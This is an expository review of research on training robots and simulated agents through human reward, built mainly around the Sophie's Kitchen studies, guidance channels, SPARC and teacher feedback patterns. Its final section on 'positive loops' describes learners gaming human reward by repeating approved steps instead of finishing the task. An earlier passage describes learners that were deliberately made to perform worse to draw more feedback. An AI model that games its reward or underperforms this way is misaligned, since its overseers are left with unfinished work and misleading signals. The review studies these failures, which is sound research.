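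Even if a negative reward does carry information about the future, the learner still has to work out what to do. The same lab built a different response into Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learned tasks through conversation. After demonstrating a task, Leonardo leaned forward and waited for feedback. If the teacher said something like "good", the robot gave more weight to its current idea of the goal. If the teacher said "no", it expected the teacher to lead it through the remaining steps, and then learned from the completed task. Leonardo treated negative feedback as a cue to continue from where it was, with help, while Sophie treated it as a cue to go back. Thomaz expects that a learner will need to do both, but it can't determine which to do from a negative reward alone.

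In the undo version, when Sophie received a reward below -0.25, it updated its Q-values as usual and then reversed its last action. Sophie could undo turning, picking up an object or putting one down, but not using one object on another, so any ingredient it had added stayed in.

Undo could prevent a disaster that an ordinary penalty would not. Suppose Sophie has picked up the eggs and turned to the empty oven. It can now turn left, turn right or put the eggs in the oven, which would end the attempt. The player sends -0.8. An ordinary learner lowers the value of the turn it has just made, but if the Q-values in its new state are all zero, it still has a one in three chance of putting the eggs in the oven next. With undo, Sophie turns away and returns to the state where it made the mistake. Turning to the oven now has a lower value, so Sophie is less likely to do it again. The player sees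 Sophie react at once, and will often see it try something else soon afterwards.

Thomaz used data from 97 people who played online to compare the undo version with the ordinary learner. All 97 people trained Sophie with positive and negative rewards.

| Average per player | Ordinary learner | With undo | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | < .001 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 | < .001 |
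| Actions before the first cake | 208.86 | 164.93 | .01 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | .01 |
| Actions in total | 255.68 | 224.2 | .095 |

The clearest benefit was that Sophie had 37% fewer failed attempts. Failures before the first cake fell by 40%, but the two figures largely count the same failures, because most failures came before the first cake in both versions. Sophie also visited 13% fewer states, so it spent less time in parts of the kitchen it didn't need to explore.

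The evidence for shorter training is weaker. Total actions fell by 12%, but players varied so much that a drop at least this large would happen by chance about one time in ten if undo made no difference. The tests looked only for improvement, and testing for a change in either direction would roughly double that probability. The reduction also came entirely before the first cake. After that, Sophie took about 59 actions on average with the undo version and 47 with the ordinary learner. Players with the undo version may simply have kept practising for longer.

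These results show that going back is a useful response to a negative reward in this game, but not that players meant the reward as a request to go back. Most mistakes in the kitchen are wrong turns or wrong pick-ups, and reversing them usually helps, even if the player meant only "that was bad." To test directly whether a penalty carried both meanings, researchers would need to ask players what they expected Sophie to do after one, or compare undo with another visible reaction, such as stopping and waiting.

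The comparison also doesn't show whether players had stopped using negative rewards because Sophie ignored them. Thomaz and colleagues expected undo to make the robot more responsive, which might bring positive and negative rewards closer to balance. But all five measures Thomaz reports are of how well Sophie learned, not of what share of rewards were negative. According to MacQuarrie, undo helped players feel that Sophie wasn't ignoring their negative rewards. If so, it solved a problem that players had noticed, but they may not have punished the robot more often as a result.

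### Praise for other robots

Thomaz and colleagues expected Sophie's players to lose interest and send fewer rewards as training went on, based on earlier work on Cobot, a software agent in an online chat community, but the players sent more. The researchers did not compare how positive the feedback was in the two studies.

Bartneck and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they measured how often people gave praise relative to their opportunities to give it. In their main experiment, 25 students played the picture game with a human partner and with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The students praised AIBO more often than the human partner, although both gave the same share of correct answers (p = .014), but punished the two equally. They also underestimated how much they praised AIBO relative to the human partner.

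Bartneck and colleagues tested whether people treated the two partners differently, not whether they were quicker to praise than to punish, so this isn't quite the bias Thomaz describes. Their result does show that people can be more generous to a robot than to a person who performs equally well.

The design also removes some explanations that are hard to separate in Sophie's Kitchen. The researchers did not tell participants whether points would affect how their partner performed, and the partner's next task was always a new picture. This gave people little reason to use points to teach AIBO and no way to use them to indicate its next answer, so something else must have led them to give it more praise.

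Participants in a study by Bartneck and colleagues were more satisfied with AIBO's performance than with a human's, even though both made the same share of errors. They had heard that the tasks were easy for people but much harder for a robot, and Bartneck and colleagues think these low expectations were the reason. Sophie's players may also have expected little, since they had read that the robot did not know how to bake a cake and would start by guessing. A correct move may therefore have seemed to deserve more credit than a wrong move deserved blame. This could produce a positive bias even in players who weren't trying to encourage the robot.

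An earlier experiment by the same team gives some support to the idea that people dislike punishing a robot. Twelve people played with a human, a computer and three robots, which they saw only as pictures. When partners made few errors, people punished AIBO less often than the human or the computer, and some participants said they found it "very cute" and did not want to punish it. But the overall differences between partners were not statistically significant, and the main experiment found no difference in punishment. Hardly anyone in the earlier experiment believed they were playing with a real robot, and only 5 of the 25 people in the main one did. The results may therefore reflect how people respond to the idea of a robot more than how they would treat a real one.

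A robot's appearance may also affect how positive people's feedback is. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports that people seemed to give more positive feedback to a cuter robot, but describes this only as a potential trend.

If people are more generous to a cute robot, that would support the social explanations, because a robot's looks don't change which of its moves are correct. The only even balance of positive and negative rewards reported in these studies came from the motivation version of Sophie's Kitchen.

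The 2025 study also changed the learning algorithm to add negative feedback at random. This was meant to stop a robot from going round in circles to collect positive reward, which could happen whatever the teacher's reason for being generous.

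## What changed when teachers got a separate way to give guidance?

When players could point at objects as well as send rewards, they trained Sophie in fewer than half as many actions. The guidance study's published results cover only how well Sophie learned, so it is much less clear whether players also began to use their rewards differently.

Many players in the first study had used reward to ask for Sophie's next action, so Thomaz proposed separate channels for guidance and reward. Guidance would affect the algorithm's choice of action, and reward would affect the update that follows. To guide Sophie, players right-clicked to put a yellow square over an object, which the instructions explained as "Pay attention to this!"

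### How guidance entered the algorithm

In the version that Thomaz sets out, the learner repeats four steps:

1. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds. If the player right-clicks on an object in that time, the learner stores the object.
2. If the learner has stored an object, Sophie picks at random among the available actions that involve it. Otherwise Sophie chooses as it did before.
3. Sophie carries out the action and pauses briefly so that the player can send a reward.
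4. The learner updates the Q-value of that action with the usual formula.

At the start of an attempt, a right-click on the bowl cuts Sophie's seven possible actions to one, so Sophie picks up the bowl. If every Q-value is zero and the player then sends a reward of 0.8, the Q-value for picking up the bowl rises by 0.24. In the original game, that increase went to the turn.

A click does not always narrow Sophie's choices to one action. Suppose Sophie has carried the flour to the table, where the bowl is. Sophie can turn left, turn right, put the flour down or use the flour on the bowl. A click on the bowl leaves only using the flour on it, but a click on the flour leaves two actions, because putting the flour down and using it on the bowl both involve the flour.

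Players could not guide Sophie's turns, because turning involves no object and clicking on the table or oven had no effect. Ten of the 28 actions in the cake example described earlier are turns, and players still had to leave those to chance or teach them through reward.

Guidance also doesn't change the Q-values by itself. If the player guides Sophie to the bowl and then sends no reward, the only reward is the game's -0.04. The value of picking up the bowl falls to 0.3 × -0.04 = -0.012, slightly below the values of the six actions Sophie has not tried. So guidance determines what Sophie tries, but Sophie learns to favor the action only if the player rewards it or it leads to something valuable later.

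### How much faster did Sophie learn?

Working alone, Thomaz first trained 20 copies of Sophie to measure how much an expert's guidance could help. In ten sessions, Thomaz sent one positive or negative reward after every action. In the other ten, Thomaz also pointed to the right object at every opportunity. The task was simpler than the players' version, with no spoon and no stirring.

The second test compared 11 players who had guidance with 17 who had only rewards.

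| Average per session | Thomaz, rewards only | Thomaz, with guidance | Players, rewards only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.52 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.44 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.89 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.44 | 62.7 |
| Time in useful states | – | – | 60.3% | 72.4% |

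In Thomaz's sessions, guidance cut actions by 39% and failures by 48%. Nearly all of the benefit came before Sophie baked its first cake. Sessions in both conditions had about two successful attempts each (attempts minus failures), so Sophie needed the same amount of practice once it had found a recipe that worked.

The players' results look even better, with 55% fewer actions. (MacQuarrie gives 39% for the participants, but that matches Thomaz's own sessions.) However, the same subtraction gives a different result here. Players without guidance made 9.6 attempts that did not end in failure, compared with 2.8 for players with guidance, and this gap accounts for about half of the difference in total attempts.

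Sophie may have needed fewer repetitions with guidance. But players chose when to stop, and those who had just steered Sophie through a cake may have been quicker to conclude that it knew the recipe. The number of failures before the first cake, which fell by 41%, is a safer measure because it does not depend on when players stopped.

All of these figures describe training, when the player could still help, so a first cake baked with guidance doesn't show that Sophie could bake one alone. The experimenter tested Sophie alone at the end of each session, and comparing those tests would have given better evidence of what it had learned.

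The number of different states is also hard to interpret, because a longer session gives Sophie more time to reach new ones. With guidance, she reached half as many states but also took fewer than half as many actions. The share of time in useful states avoids this problem. Thomaz counts a state as useful if it lies on a route to a cake that never repeats a state and is at most 25% longer than the shortest route. This share rose from 60.3% to 72.4% with guidance, which is good evidence that guidance kept Sophie closer to the task.

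Guidance probably cut training time by a smaller percentage than it cut the number of actions, because Sophie waited 1.5 seconds for guidance before each action. If players without guidance trained for half an hour, as in the first study, each action took about 2.2 seconds. With the wait, each action would take 3.7 seconds, so 368 actions would take about 23 minutes, roughly a quarter less time.

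### Were the two groups comparable?

With only 28 players, a few unusually patient or unlucky people could have shifted the averages. As in the undo study, the tests were one-sided, checking only for improvement, but every reported p-value would still be below the usual threshold of 0.05 if doubled.

A more serious problem is that players may not have been randomly assigned to the two groups. Thomaz describes random assignment for the online studies but not for this one. According to the thesis, the team recruited "additional people" to play with guidance, which suggests that the comparison group may have been the players from the first study. The averages also suggest this. An average of 816.44 actions is possible with 18 players, the number in the first study, but not with 17, because the total number of actions must be a whole number (14,696 for 18 players).

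If these were the same people, they lacked the guidance group's yellow square and also had object-specific rewards, which many of them used to send hints that Sophie could not follow. Part of the improvement might then have come from removing that misleading option.

### Did players use reward differently?

The guidance study offers no direct evidence that teachers moved their requests from the reward bar to the new control. If they had, rewards should have followed useful moves more closely, and fewer should have arrived just after Sophie turned towards the shelf. Thomaz reports neither measure. The empty-bowl test could not show a change either, because it relied on object-specific rewards, which the guidance version did not have.

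Faster learning can't show whether a guidance channel makes rewards easier to interpret, because the channel also gives the learner new information. When Sophie chooses wrongly among seven actions, a negative reward rules out one of them, whereas a click on the bowl rules out six before Sophie acts.

In Thomaz's own sessions, this extra information was enough to produce a large improvement. Thomaz gave rewards in the same way in both conditions, so a change in Thomaz's use of reward can't explain the 39% reduction in actions. The extra information could also explain the players' improvement, even if they kept sending anticipatory rewards just as often.

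Giving some players a yellow square that Sophie ignored could separate the two effects. These players could make requests without affecting Sophie's choices, so any advantage over players with only a reward bar would have to come from clearer rewards. They would probably soon notice that the square did nothing, as players in the first study did with object-specific rewards, so only the early part of each session would be informative.

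A robot experiment shows why even a change in the rewards would be hard to interpret. Suay (2016) taught Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sort plain and patterned objects into two cups, using a close copy of the Sophie's Kitchen controls. Suay was the only teacher and followed a fixed procedure, giving a reward after each of the robot's first 20 actions and, after that, only for a short period following a mistake. In half the sessions, Suay also gave guidance.

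In the simpler version of the task, guidance reduced the average session from about 135 actions to 82, and from 18 minutes to 14. In a version with 6,480 possible states, it reduced the average session from about 367 actions to 201, and from 55 minutes to 31. Guidance therefore seemed to help more when the robot had more to learn, but each average comes from only three sessions, which is too few to be sure.

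In the harder version, the total reward also changed sign, averaging 58 with guidance and about -75 without. This was because the robot made fewer mistakes with guidance and so earned fewer penalties, not because Suay had become more generous. If the Sophie's Kitchen logs showed that players who could give guidance sent a larger share of positive rewards, the explanation could be the same.

Suay later had 31 people train the Nao to pick small toy bugs off a table, spending ten minutes with each of three teaching methods, one of which combined reward and guidance. Suay reports that people used this method as its designers had intended, rewarding most correct actions, punishing most incorrect ones and using guidance to narrow down the next choice. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that people keep reward and guidance separate when they have a control for each. But Suay gives no counts,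 and no group had reward alone, so we can't tell whether the guidance control caused this behavior.

### Is advice better than critique?

Another experiment compared the two kinds of message by letting people use only one at a time. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, had 24 people each train two learners, in random order, by speaking to them. In the game, the learner had to find an injured person and take them to an exit while avoiding a radiation leak. People gave one learner critique after it had acted, such as "That's great", and gave the other advice using only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

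People took less time to train the learner that accepted guidance than the one that did not, and it earned more reward and finished the task in fewer steps. They also found it less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used what they said. The number of messages did not differ significantly, so the improvements did not seem to come from people saying more.

The learners differed in more than the type of message they received. The learner that took advice kept following an instruction for several steps and applied it again whenever it returned to the same place, so saying "right" once could have the same effect as saying it five times. The four words were also easy for software to interpret, whereas critique could take any form, and a program trained on film reviews had to classify each comment as positive or not. Some of the frustration may have come from comments that the program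 misclassified.

Krening and Feigh's simulations remove some of these differences. A program replaced the human teacher, so there was no speech to misinterpret, and each piece of advice counted for only one step. The learner with advice on 20% of its steps still improved faster than the learner with critique on 98%. The program drew both kinds of message from the same list of correct moves, so neither learner had a better-informed teacher. But the learners still used the messages differently, with the first always obeying advice it had received for a location and the second only adjusting its estimates in response to critique.

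The people in the experiment cared a lot about being obeyed. According to Krening and Feigh, they were frustrated when they felt powerless, when the learner did not respond at once, and when they couldn't see how it had used their input. An earlier version that followed advice only some of the time was more frustrating because it seemed to ignore what people told it. Sophie's guidance channel avoids this problem when a click leaves Sophie only one possible action. But when more than one is possible, a player who clicks on the flour to have Sophie use it may see Sophie put it down instead.

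Advice can change what the learner ends up doing as well as how quickly it learns. In one simulation, four instructions led the learner around the radiation in 12 steps, for a total reward of 100. The shortest route passed next to the radiation, took 10 steps and earned 102, but the learner kept to the longer route because its teacher had advised it. A player can also use guidance to show Sophie a route, but the guidance doesn't bind her later choices, which depend on her Q-values.

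### How far should guidance go?

Suay designed the Nao's guidance so that the robot always had a choice. A click narrowed eleven actions to between two and five. Suay was concerned that a teacher who picks every action is just giving a demonstration. The robot then explores nothing, so it can become only as good as its teacher, and it learns little about what to do in situations the teacher never showed it.

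*Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) tests the opposite approach in Sophie's Kitchen. Its method, SPARC, gives the teacher control over every action, and the teacher never sends a reward. Sophie looks at the object or location it plans to use next and waits two seconds. If the teacher does nothing, Sophie goes ahead, and the learner records a reward of 0.25. If the teacher right-clicks on something else, Sophie uses that instead, and the learner records a reward of 0.5 for the new action.

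SPARC lets the teacher replace a planned action, whereas the buttons that Knox and colleagues added for the robot Nexi only let people judge one. The teacher can also direct Sophie's turns by clicking on locations. In the earlier example, Sophie is holding the eggs in front of the empty oven. Under the original guidance rule, the teacher can click only on the eggs, and doing so would cause the disaster. With SPARC, the teacher can click on the table to make Sophie turn away.

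Forty people used both SPARC and a version of the original method with reward, guidance, gaze and undo, with half starting on each. They trained Sophie in three sessions per method, each up to 25 minutes long, and after each session Sophie tried to bake the cake alone. Senft and colleagues scored each attempt from 0 to 6 by how many recipe steps it completed.

Sophie scored higher after training with SPARC, whichever method people had used first. Among people using their first method, the median training time in the first session was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16.3 minutes with reward and guidance. By the third session, the medians had fallen to 2.5 and 6.2 minutes. SPARC also led to fewer failures during training, and people rated it as less work. More than half of them taught the whole recipe without a failure in their last SPARC session.

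Out of 120 sessions with SPARC, 79 ended with Sophie baking the cake alone. With reward and guidance, only 5 of the 40 participants (12.5%) ever achieved this. This is surprising, since nearly everyone in the first Sophie's Kitchen study had succeeded with reward alone.

Senft and colleagues point out that their participants knew less about machine learning than the original players did. Their participants rated their familiarity at 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 for the original players. The game also differed. Senft and colleagues did not have the original code, so they rebuilt the kitchen from its published description and changed the learning rule in two ways that matter here.

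The new update used the best Q-value in the state Sophie had just left, rather than in the state it had reached, so value could not spread backwards from later successes. Sophie also now always chose the action with the highest Q-value, whereas the original version chose more randomly.

These changes cause a problem when a teacher guides Sophie but forgets to reward it. Suppose all the Q-values start at zero, the learning rate is still 0.3, and the teacher guides Sophie to the bowl without sending a reward. The game's own penalty lowers the value of picking up the bowl to -0.012. On the next attempt, Sophie will choose one of the other six actions unless the teacher guides it again, and later success will never correct the value. With SPARC, the same guidance brings an automatic reward of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.15, so Sophie will plan to pick up the bowl next time.

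Senft and colleagues attribute most of the failures to people who did not reward correct actions consistently. The 12.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well people can teach with guidance under the original learning rule. It does show how much the method depends on regular rewards from people, which SPARC does not require.

The comparison of experts is less open to this objection. One of the researchers trained Sophie five times with each method, following the best possible strategy, and succeeded every time. Training took 36 seconds on average with SPARC and four and a half minutes with reward and guidance. Sophie never failed along the way with SPARC, but she failed an average of 3.2 times with reward and guidance, even though the trainer knew exactly what to do and could point her to objects.

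Thirty-eight of the 40 participants said they preferred SPARC, and half of all participants explained their choice in terms of control. Ten people nevertheless found reward and guidance more natural, and one described it as "more like real learning". The way people taught with a reward bar in the Sophie's Kitchen studies therefore may not be the way they would choose to teach if they had something better.

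Suay's study with the toy bugs, which tested methods Suay had not invented, points in the same direction. The robot learned to pick up and sweep most accurately when it asked for help if it was unsure and the teacher chose the action. Reward and guidance fitted people's behaviour best, but ten minutes was not long enough for most of them to teach the task well.

Suay's argument for leaving the robot some choice is still persuasive, but it hardly applies in the kitchen, where players have the recipe and Sophie can discover little that they don't already know. SPARC in this setting is close to remote control, except that Sophie remembers what the teacher had it do. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that Sophie could have just replayed its teacher's actions, but they note that learning let it drop unnecessary loops and continue from any point in the sequence. Full control would be less useful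 to a teacher who could recognise a good cake but didn't know how to bake one.

SPARC can also misread people in a new way, because it treats silence as approval. If a teacher waited more than two seconds to see whether Sophie would recover from a mistake, as supervisors sometimes did in Zhu, Meger and Dudek's experiments, the learner would reward the mistake.

With the original learning rate and discount factor, the value of a mistaken action rises from zero to about 0.21 after the teacher has let it pass three times. If the teacher then corrects Sophie, the value of the right action rises from zero to about 0.20. The mistake still has the higher value, so Sophie would plan it again the next time it was in that state, and the teacher would have to repeat the correction.

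## How did teachers change their methods as they watched the robot?

Players in the first study rewarded Sophie more often as training went on, and many stopped giving object-specific rewards. They said they made both changes because of how they saw the robot respond. Unlike a programmer's reward function, the players' use of rewards changed during training, so the same number from the same player could mean different things at different points in a session.

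### Rewards became more frequent

Players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Thomaz and Breazeal divided each session into quarters by time and found that the ratio rose over the first three, though they had expected it to fall. By the third quarter, many players were giving close to one reward per action, or more. The researchers don't report the ratio for the last quarter.

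Thomaz and colleagues attributed the rise to a change in players' mental models of how the robot learned. Many players told the experimenter that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie didn't react to it straight away. Many also described Sophie as a "stage" learner that seemed to make large improvements all at once.

This is a good description of how Q-learning looks to an observer, because a reward has no visible effect until Sophie is back in the state where it earned that reward. After a disaster returns everything to the shelf, Sophie may suddenly carry out several rewarded steps in a row.

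The ratio could also have risen without any change in how people taught. For example, if a player responds to 90% of good moves and 50% of bad ones, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82 when the share of good moves grows from 50% to 80%. Players may also have become quicker with the reward bar. The interviews support the researchers' explanation, because people described deciding to give more rewards, but we don't know how many did so.

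Thomaz and colleagues point out that a rising rate is the opposite of what Q-learning needs. If a player sends 0.8 every time Sophie picks up the bowl, and the next state has no value yet, the first reward raises the Q-value by 0.24, the second by 0.17 and the fifth by less than 0.06. The first reward also changes Sophie's behaviour the most, because it raises the value of picking up the bowl above alternatives that are still at zero. Late rewards can still be useful, though, because Sophie may not reach the oven with a full tray until well into the session, and the first reward for a move there matters as much as the first reward for the bowl did.

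The rise in feedback in Sophie's Kitchen is probably not a general rule about human teachers. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that, in earlier research with a learner called TAMER, people gave plenty of feedback at the start of training and very little later on. TAMER predicts how much reward a person would give each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. It can improve quickly, which may give its trainers less reason to continue.

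An experiment by Knox, Glass and colleagues in *How humans teach agents* bears on whether people give more feedback when they believe it helps. They asked 57 students to judge a TAMER learner's moves in Tetris. Some knew the learner was using their feedback, while the others thought they were commenting on a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their learners performed about equally well.

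This counts against a simple link between believing that feedback works and giving more of it. But both groups had instructions on which button to press after a good or bad move, and both responded to a high proportion of moves, which left little room for a difference. Sophie's players could also see the robot improve, which may affect people more than being told that it can learn.

### Players stopped clicking on objects

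Thomaz and colleagues compared the first and last quarters of each session and found that many people had tried object-specific rewards early on and later dropped them. Many players said the rewards didn't seem to be working.

Thomaz and colleagues conclude that players had detected that an object-specific reward had the same effect as a general one. But a player who clicked on the bowl to ask for it could see that this didn't work without comparing the two kinds of reward, because Sophie kept picking up other things.

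Some players may also have stopped giving hints because Sophie no longer needed them, for example when it was already going straight for the bowl. The interviews show that disappointment was a common reason, but we can't tell the two reasons apart from the logs.

Players who dropped the clicks didn't necessarily stop giving guidance. They might have kept hinting with general rewards, or they might have switched to judging what Sophie had just done. If they switched, a reward of 0.5 would have meant "pick up the bowl" in the third minute and "you were right to pick up the bowl" in the twentieth.

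Sophie's update rule treats both rewards the same way. Old rewards gradually lose influence, because each update keeps only 70% of the previous Q-value. If a misread hint has raised the value of a turn by 0.24, five more turns that bring no reward and lead to no state of value will reduce this to about 0.04. But the Q-value changes only when Sophie takes that action again, so an early mistake can last a long time in a part of the kitchen Sophie rarely visits.

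### How well do teachers understand the learner?

Thomaz and colleagues write that many players quickly developed the right mental model of the robot. Later work suggests that people are better at seeing whether a machine is learning than at working out how it learns.

In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One used Q-learning to clean a room without breaking the furniture, and the other used a different algorithm to push a box of medicine across a table. The viewers' estimates of how much each robot had learned closely followed its actual progress.

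The viewers' explanations of how the robots made decisions were less accurate. The researchers sorted the comments and found 90 that described planning or choosing by expected results, 65 that described relying on experience, and 49 that described random or trial-and-error choices. One viewer thought the cleaning robot was "calculating the right path where the dirt is", but a Q-learner looks up the value of each action in its current state rather than calculating a path. The viewers couldn't give feedback, so the study didn't test how such beliefs would have affected their teaching.

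For *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues recruited 791 people online to train simulated dogs that learned by Q-learning. Each dog had to learn to walk home from any of four tiles in a row, but always started on the tile next to its home. Teachers therefore had to get the dog to walk away from home before they could teach it to come back from the far tiles.

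The researchers varied the dogs' learning rates and discount factors. They proved that these settings make no difference to a perfect teacher who knows how the dog learns and can see its Q-values. Such a teacher would need about 11 steps on average. If people found some dogs easier to teach, those dogs were presumably closer to what people expected of a learner.

People taught best when the learning rate was high and the discount factor was low. A dog with these settings changes a lot after each reward and gives little weight to later rewards. This suggests that people expect a reward to have a large and immediate effect on the action they are judging. Sophie's players seem to have expected something similar, since they gave up on clicks that produced no visible response.

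### Letting players see Sophie's uncertainty

If teachers adapt to what they see, a learner might get better teaching by showing more of its internal state. Thomaz tested this in the online kitchen with two groups, both of which could send rewards and guidance. For one group, Sophie also looked for one second at the object of each action it was considering, so it usually looked around longer when it had more options. As it became more certain, it acted sooner.

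Looking time wasn't an exact measure of uncertainty, because turning involves no object for Sophie to look at. At the start of the online game, Sophie could turn left, turn right, or pick up the flour, the eggs or the tray. If all five actions had the same Q-value, it looked around for three seconds. When only the two turns were available, it didn't look at anything, even if it had no preference between them.

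Thomaz measured the share of each player's guidance that came when Sophie had few options and the share that came when it had many. With gaze, the share given when uncertainty was low (three options or fewer) fell from 85% to 79%, and the share given when uncertainty was high (three or more) rose from 36% to 48%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because moments with exactly three options count in both classes.

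The size of the overlap shows how much guidance came at exactly three options. Without gaze, the two classes add up to 121%, so the share was 21%. With gaze they add up to 127%, so it was 27%. Subtracting these gives three classes that don't overlap:

| Options Sophie was considering | Share of guidance without gaze | Share of guidance with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 21% | 27% |
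| 4 or 5 | 15% | 21% |

Teachers shifted their guidance towards moments when Sophie had more options, but they still gave about half of it when she had only one or two. The statistical evidence is modest. The tests imply a sample of 53 players and were again one-sided (p = .015 for low uncertainty and .027 for high). Doubling the p-values to make them two-sided gives .03 and .054, the second just above the usual .05 threshold.

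Thomaz concludes that players gave more guidance when Sophie needed it and less otherwise. But the results report only the share of guidance given when Sophie was uncertain, so they don't show whether players sent more messages at those moments. It also isn't clear how often Sophie was uncertain in each group. If Sophie had many options more often in the gaze version, a larger share of the guidance would have come at those times even if players weren't trying to time it that way.

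Extra time is another possible explanation. When Sophie looked at several objects, players had longer to click before it acted. In the version without gaze, the wait was the same however many options Sophie had. Some players may therefore have responded to the longer pause without understanding what the looking meant.

A later experiment makes this more plausible. In *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016), 60 people trained a virtual dog to carry out commands such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. The dog walked more slowly when it was unsure which action was best. People gave more feedback at those moments, and the dog did better on several measures than dogs that moved at a constant speed. The slowing dog didn't look at the things it was considering, so a change of pace may be enough to improve the timing of people's feedback.

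According to Li, Whiteson and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, the robot's gaze led teachers in Sophie's Kitchen to give less redundant guidance but didn't improve learning any further.

### When more feedback made learners worse

Visible signs of confusion can help a teacher catch mistakes. Thomaz tested this in another experiment with the robot Leonardo. People taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. With one group, Leonardo followed the conversation with its eyes and looked puzzled when it didn't understand, while with the other it showed only the behavior the task required.

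The average time was 105 seconds with the extra signals and 176 without, although with nine people in each group the difference could be due to chance (p = .082). The benefit seemed to come from dealing with errors. When there was at most one error, the averages were 90 seconds with the signals and 82 without, but when there were more, they were 112 with the signals and 293 without.

Other displays have led people to give more feedback without improving what the learner learned. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), 51 people trained TAMER learners to play Tetris over up to seven days. One group saw a chart of how many lines the learner had cleared in each game, another saw a chart of the learner's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

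| Group | Feedback compared with no chart | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| No chart | – | 926.5 |
| Performance chart | 1.7 times | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty chart | 3.9 times | 645.1 |

The uncertainty group's learners scored below the others throughout training, although the differences in final scores were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that people tried to improve whatever the chart measured. The program counted a situation as uncertain if it differed from those in which it had already received feedback, so any feedback, even if wrong, would lower the uncertainty shown on the chart.

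To test this explanation, the researchers took the data from the group with no chart and added random feedback to a quarter of the moves that people had left unrewarded. Learners trained on the altered data finished with scores close to those of the uncertainty group. Careless feedback could therefore explain the low scores, though the test doesn't show that people actually gave it. Sophie's gaze was harder to misuse in this way, because when Sophie looked around depended on the Q-values of its options rather than on how much feedback it had received.

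A learner might also draw more feedback from its teacher by performing badly. In a second Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues made some learners choose worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this produced no reliable increase in feedback, and these learners played worse than those that always chose the move they rated highest. Among people who had already trained their learner fairly well, the worse moves seemed to bring more feedback, but the evidence was weak (p < .1).

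Knox and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the misbehaving learners did worse. Trainers may have become frustrated and given poorer feedback. Or their feedback may have been sound but less useful, because it taught the learner to tell bad moves from mediocre ones when it needed to tell good moves from the best ones.

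## What goes wrong when a learner maximises this feedback as reward?

A learner that maximises human reward may learn to avoid the goal its teacher wants it to reach. Finishing the task ends the rewards, so the learner may collect more by repeating steps the teacher approves of without finishing. A repeatable cycle that earns positive human reward this way is called a positive loop.

Knox and Stone called this problem "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). Researchers who wrote reward functions by hand already knew about such cycles, but Knox and Stone connected them to people's habit of sending mostly positive rewards.

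### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

Suppose a player sends Sophie 0.5 for every acceptable action. Sophie picks up the spoon, puts it down and picks it up again, and a relaxed player approves each time. With a discount factor of 0.75, doing this forever is worth:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.75) = 2

Suppose that Sophie carries out k acceptable actions and then finishes the cake, which earns 1 and ends the attempt. The k rewards are worth 2 × (1 − 0.75ᵏ) and the cake adds 0.75ᵏ, so the total is 2 − 0.75ᵏ, which is always less than the 2 that the loop is worth. With ten actions to go before the last one, the total is 1.94, only slightly less than the loop. If the next action would finish the cake, the total is 1, half as much as the loop.

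More generally, let r be the reward for each action and G the value of reaching the goal. A learner that can loop forever does better to do so whenever:

r / (1 − γ) > G

The loop is better however far away the goal is, and the distance only changes by how much. Players could not fix this by sending a huge reward for the cake, because the maximum was 1.

| Discount factor | Value of a loop at 0.5 per action | Reward per action above which a loop beats a goal worth 1 |
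|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | No limit | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0, the learner counts only the reward for its next action. When it can finish the cake, it does, because 1 is more than 0.5. But it can no longer plan. Fetching the bowl has no value unless the player rewards that action, because the learner ignores the later reward for the cake. And if the player sends 0.5 for every acceptable move, the learner has no reason to choose the useful ones.

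Most teachers would not praise every step of a loop, so suppose the player sends 0.5 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. Suppose also that finishing is worth 1. One step from the goal, going back and forth is worth 0.86 with a discount factor of 0.75, so the learner finishes. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worth about 25, so the learner keeps going back and forth. For finishing to be better, the player would have to send a penalty of at least 0.475 for each backward step, nearly as large as the reward for a forward step.

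A mistake followed by a correction can also form a loop. If a player sends -0.3 when Sophie picks up the spoon too early and 0.5 when it puts the spoon back, Sophie gains reward by repeating both actions. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that, to prevent this, the penalty for causing a problem would have to exceed all the rewards for the good moves that repair it. The teacher would therefore need to keep track of whole sequences of rewards.

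### When does a constant bonus matter?

A generous teacher may in effect add a bonus to every reward. A bonus of c per action adds this much to the value of an attempt that lasts n actions:

c × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

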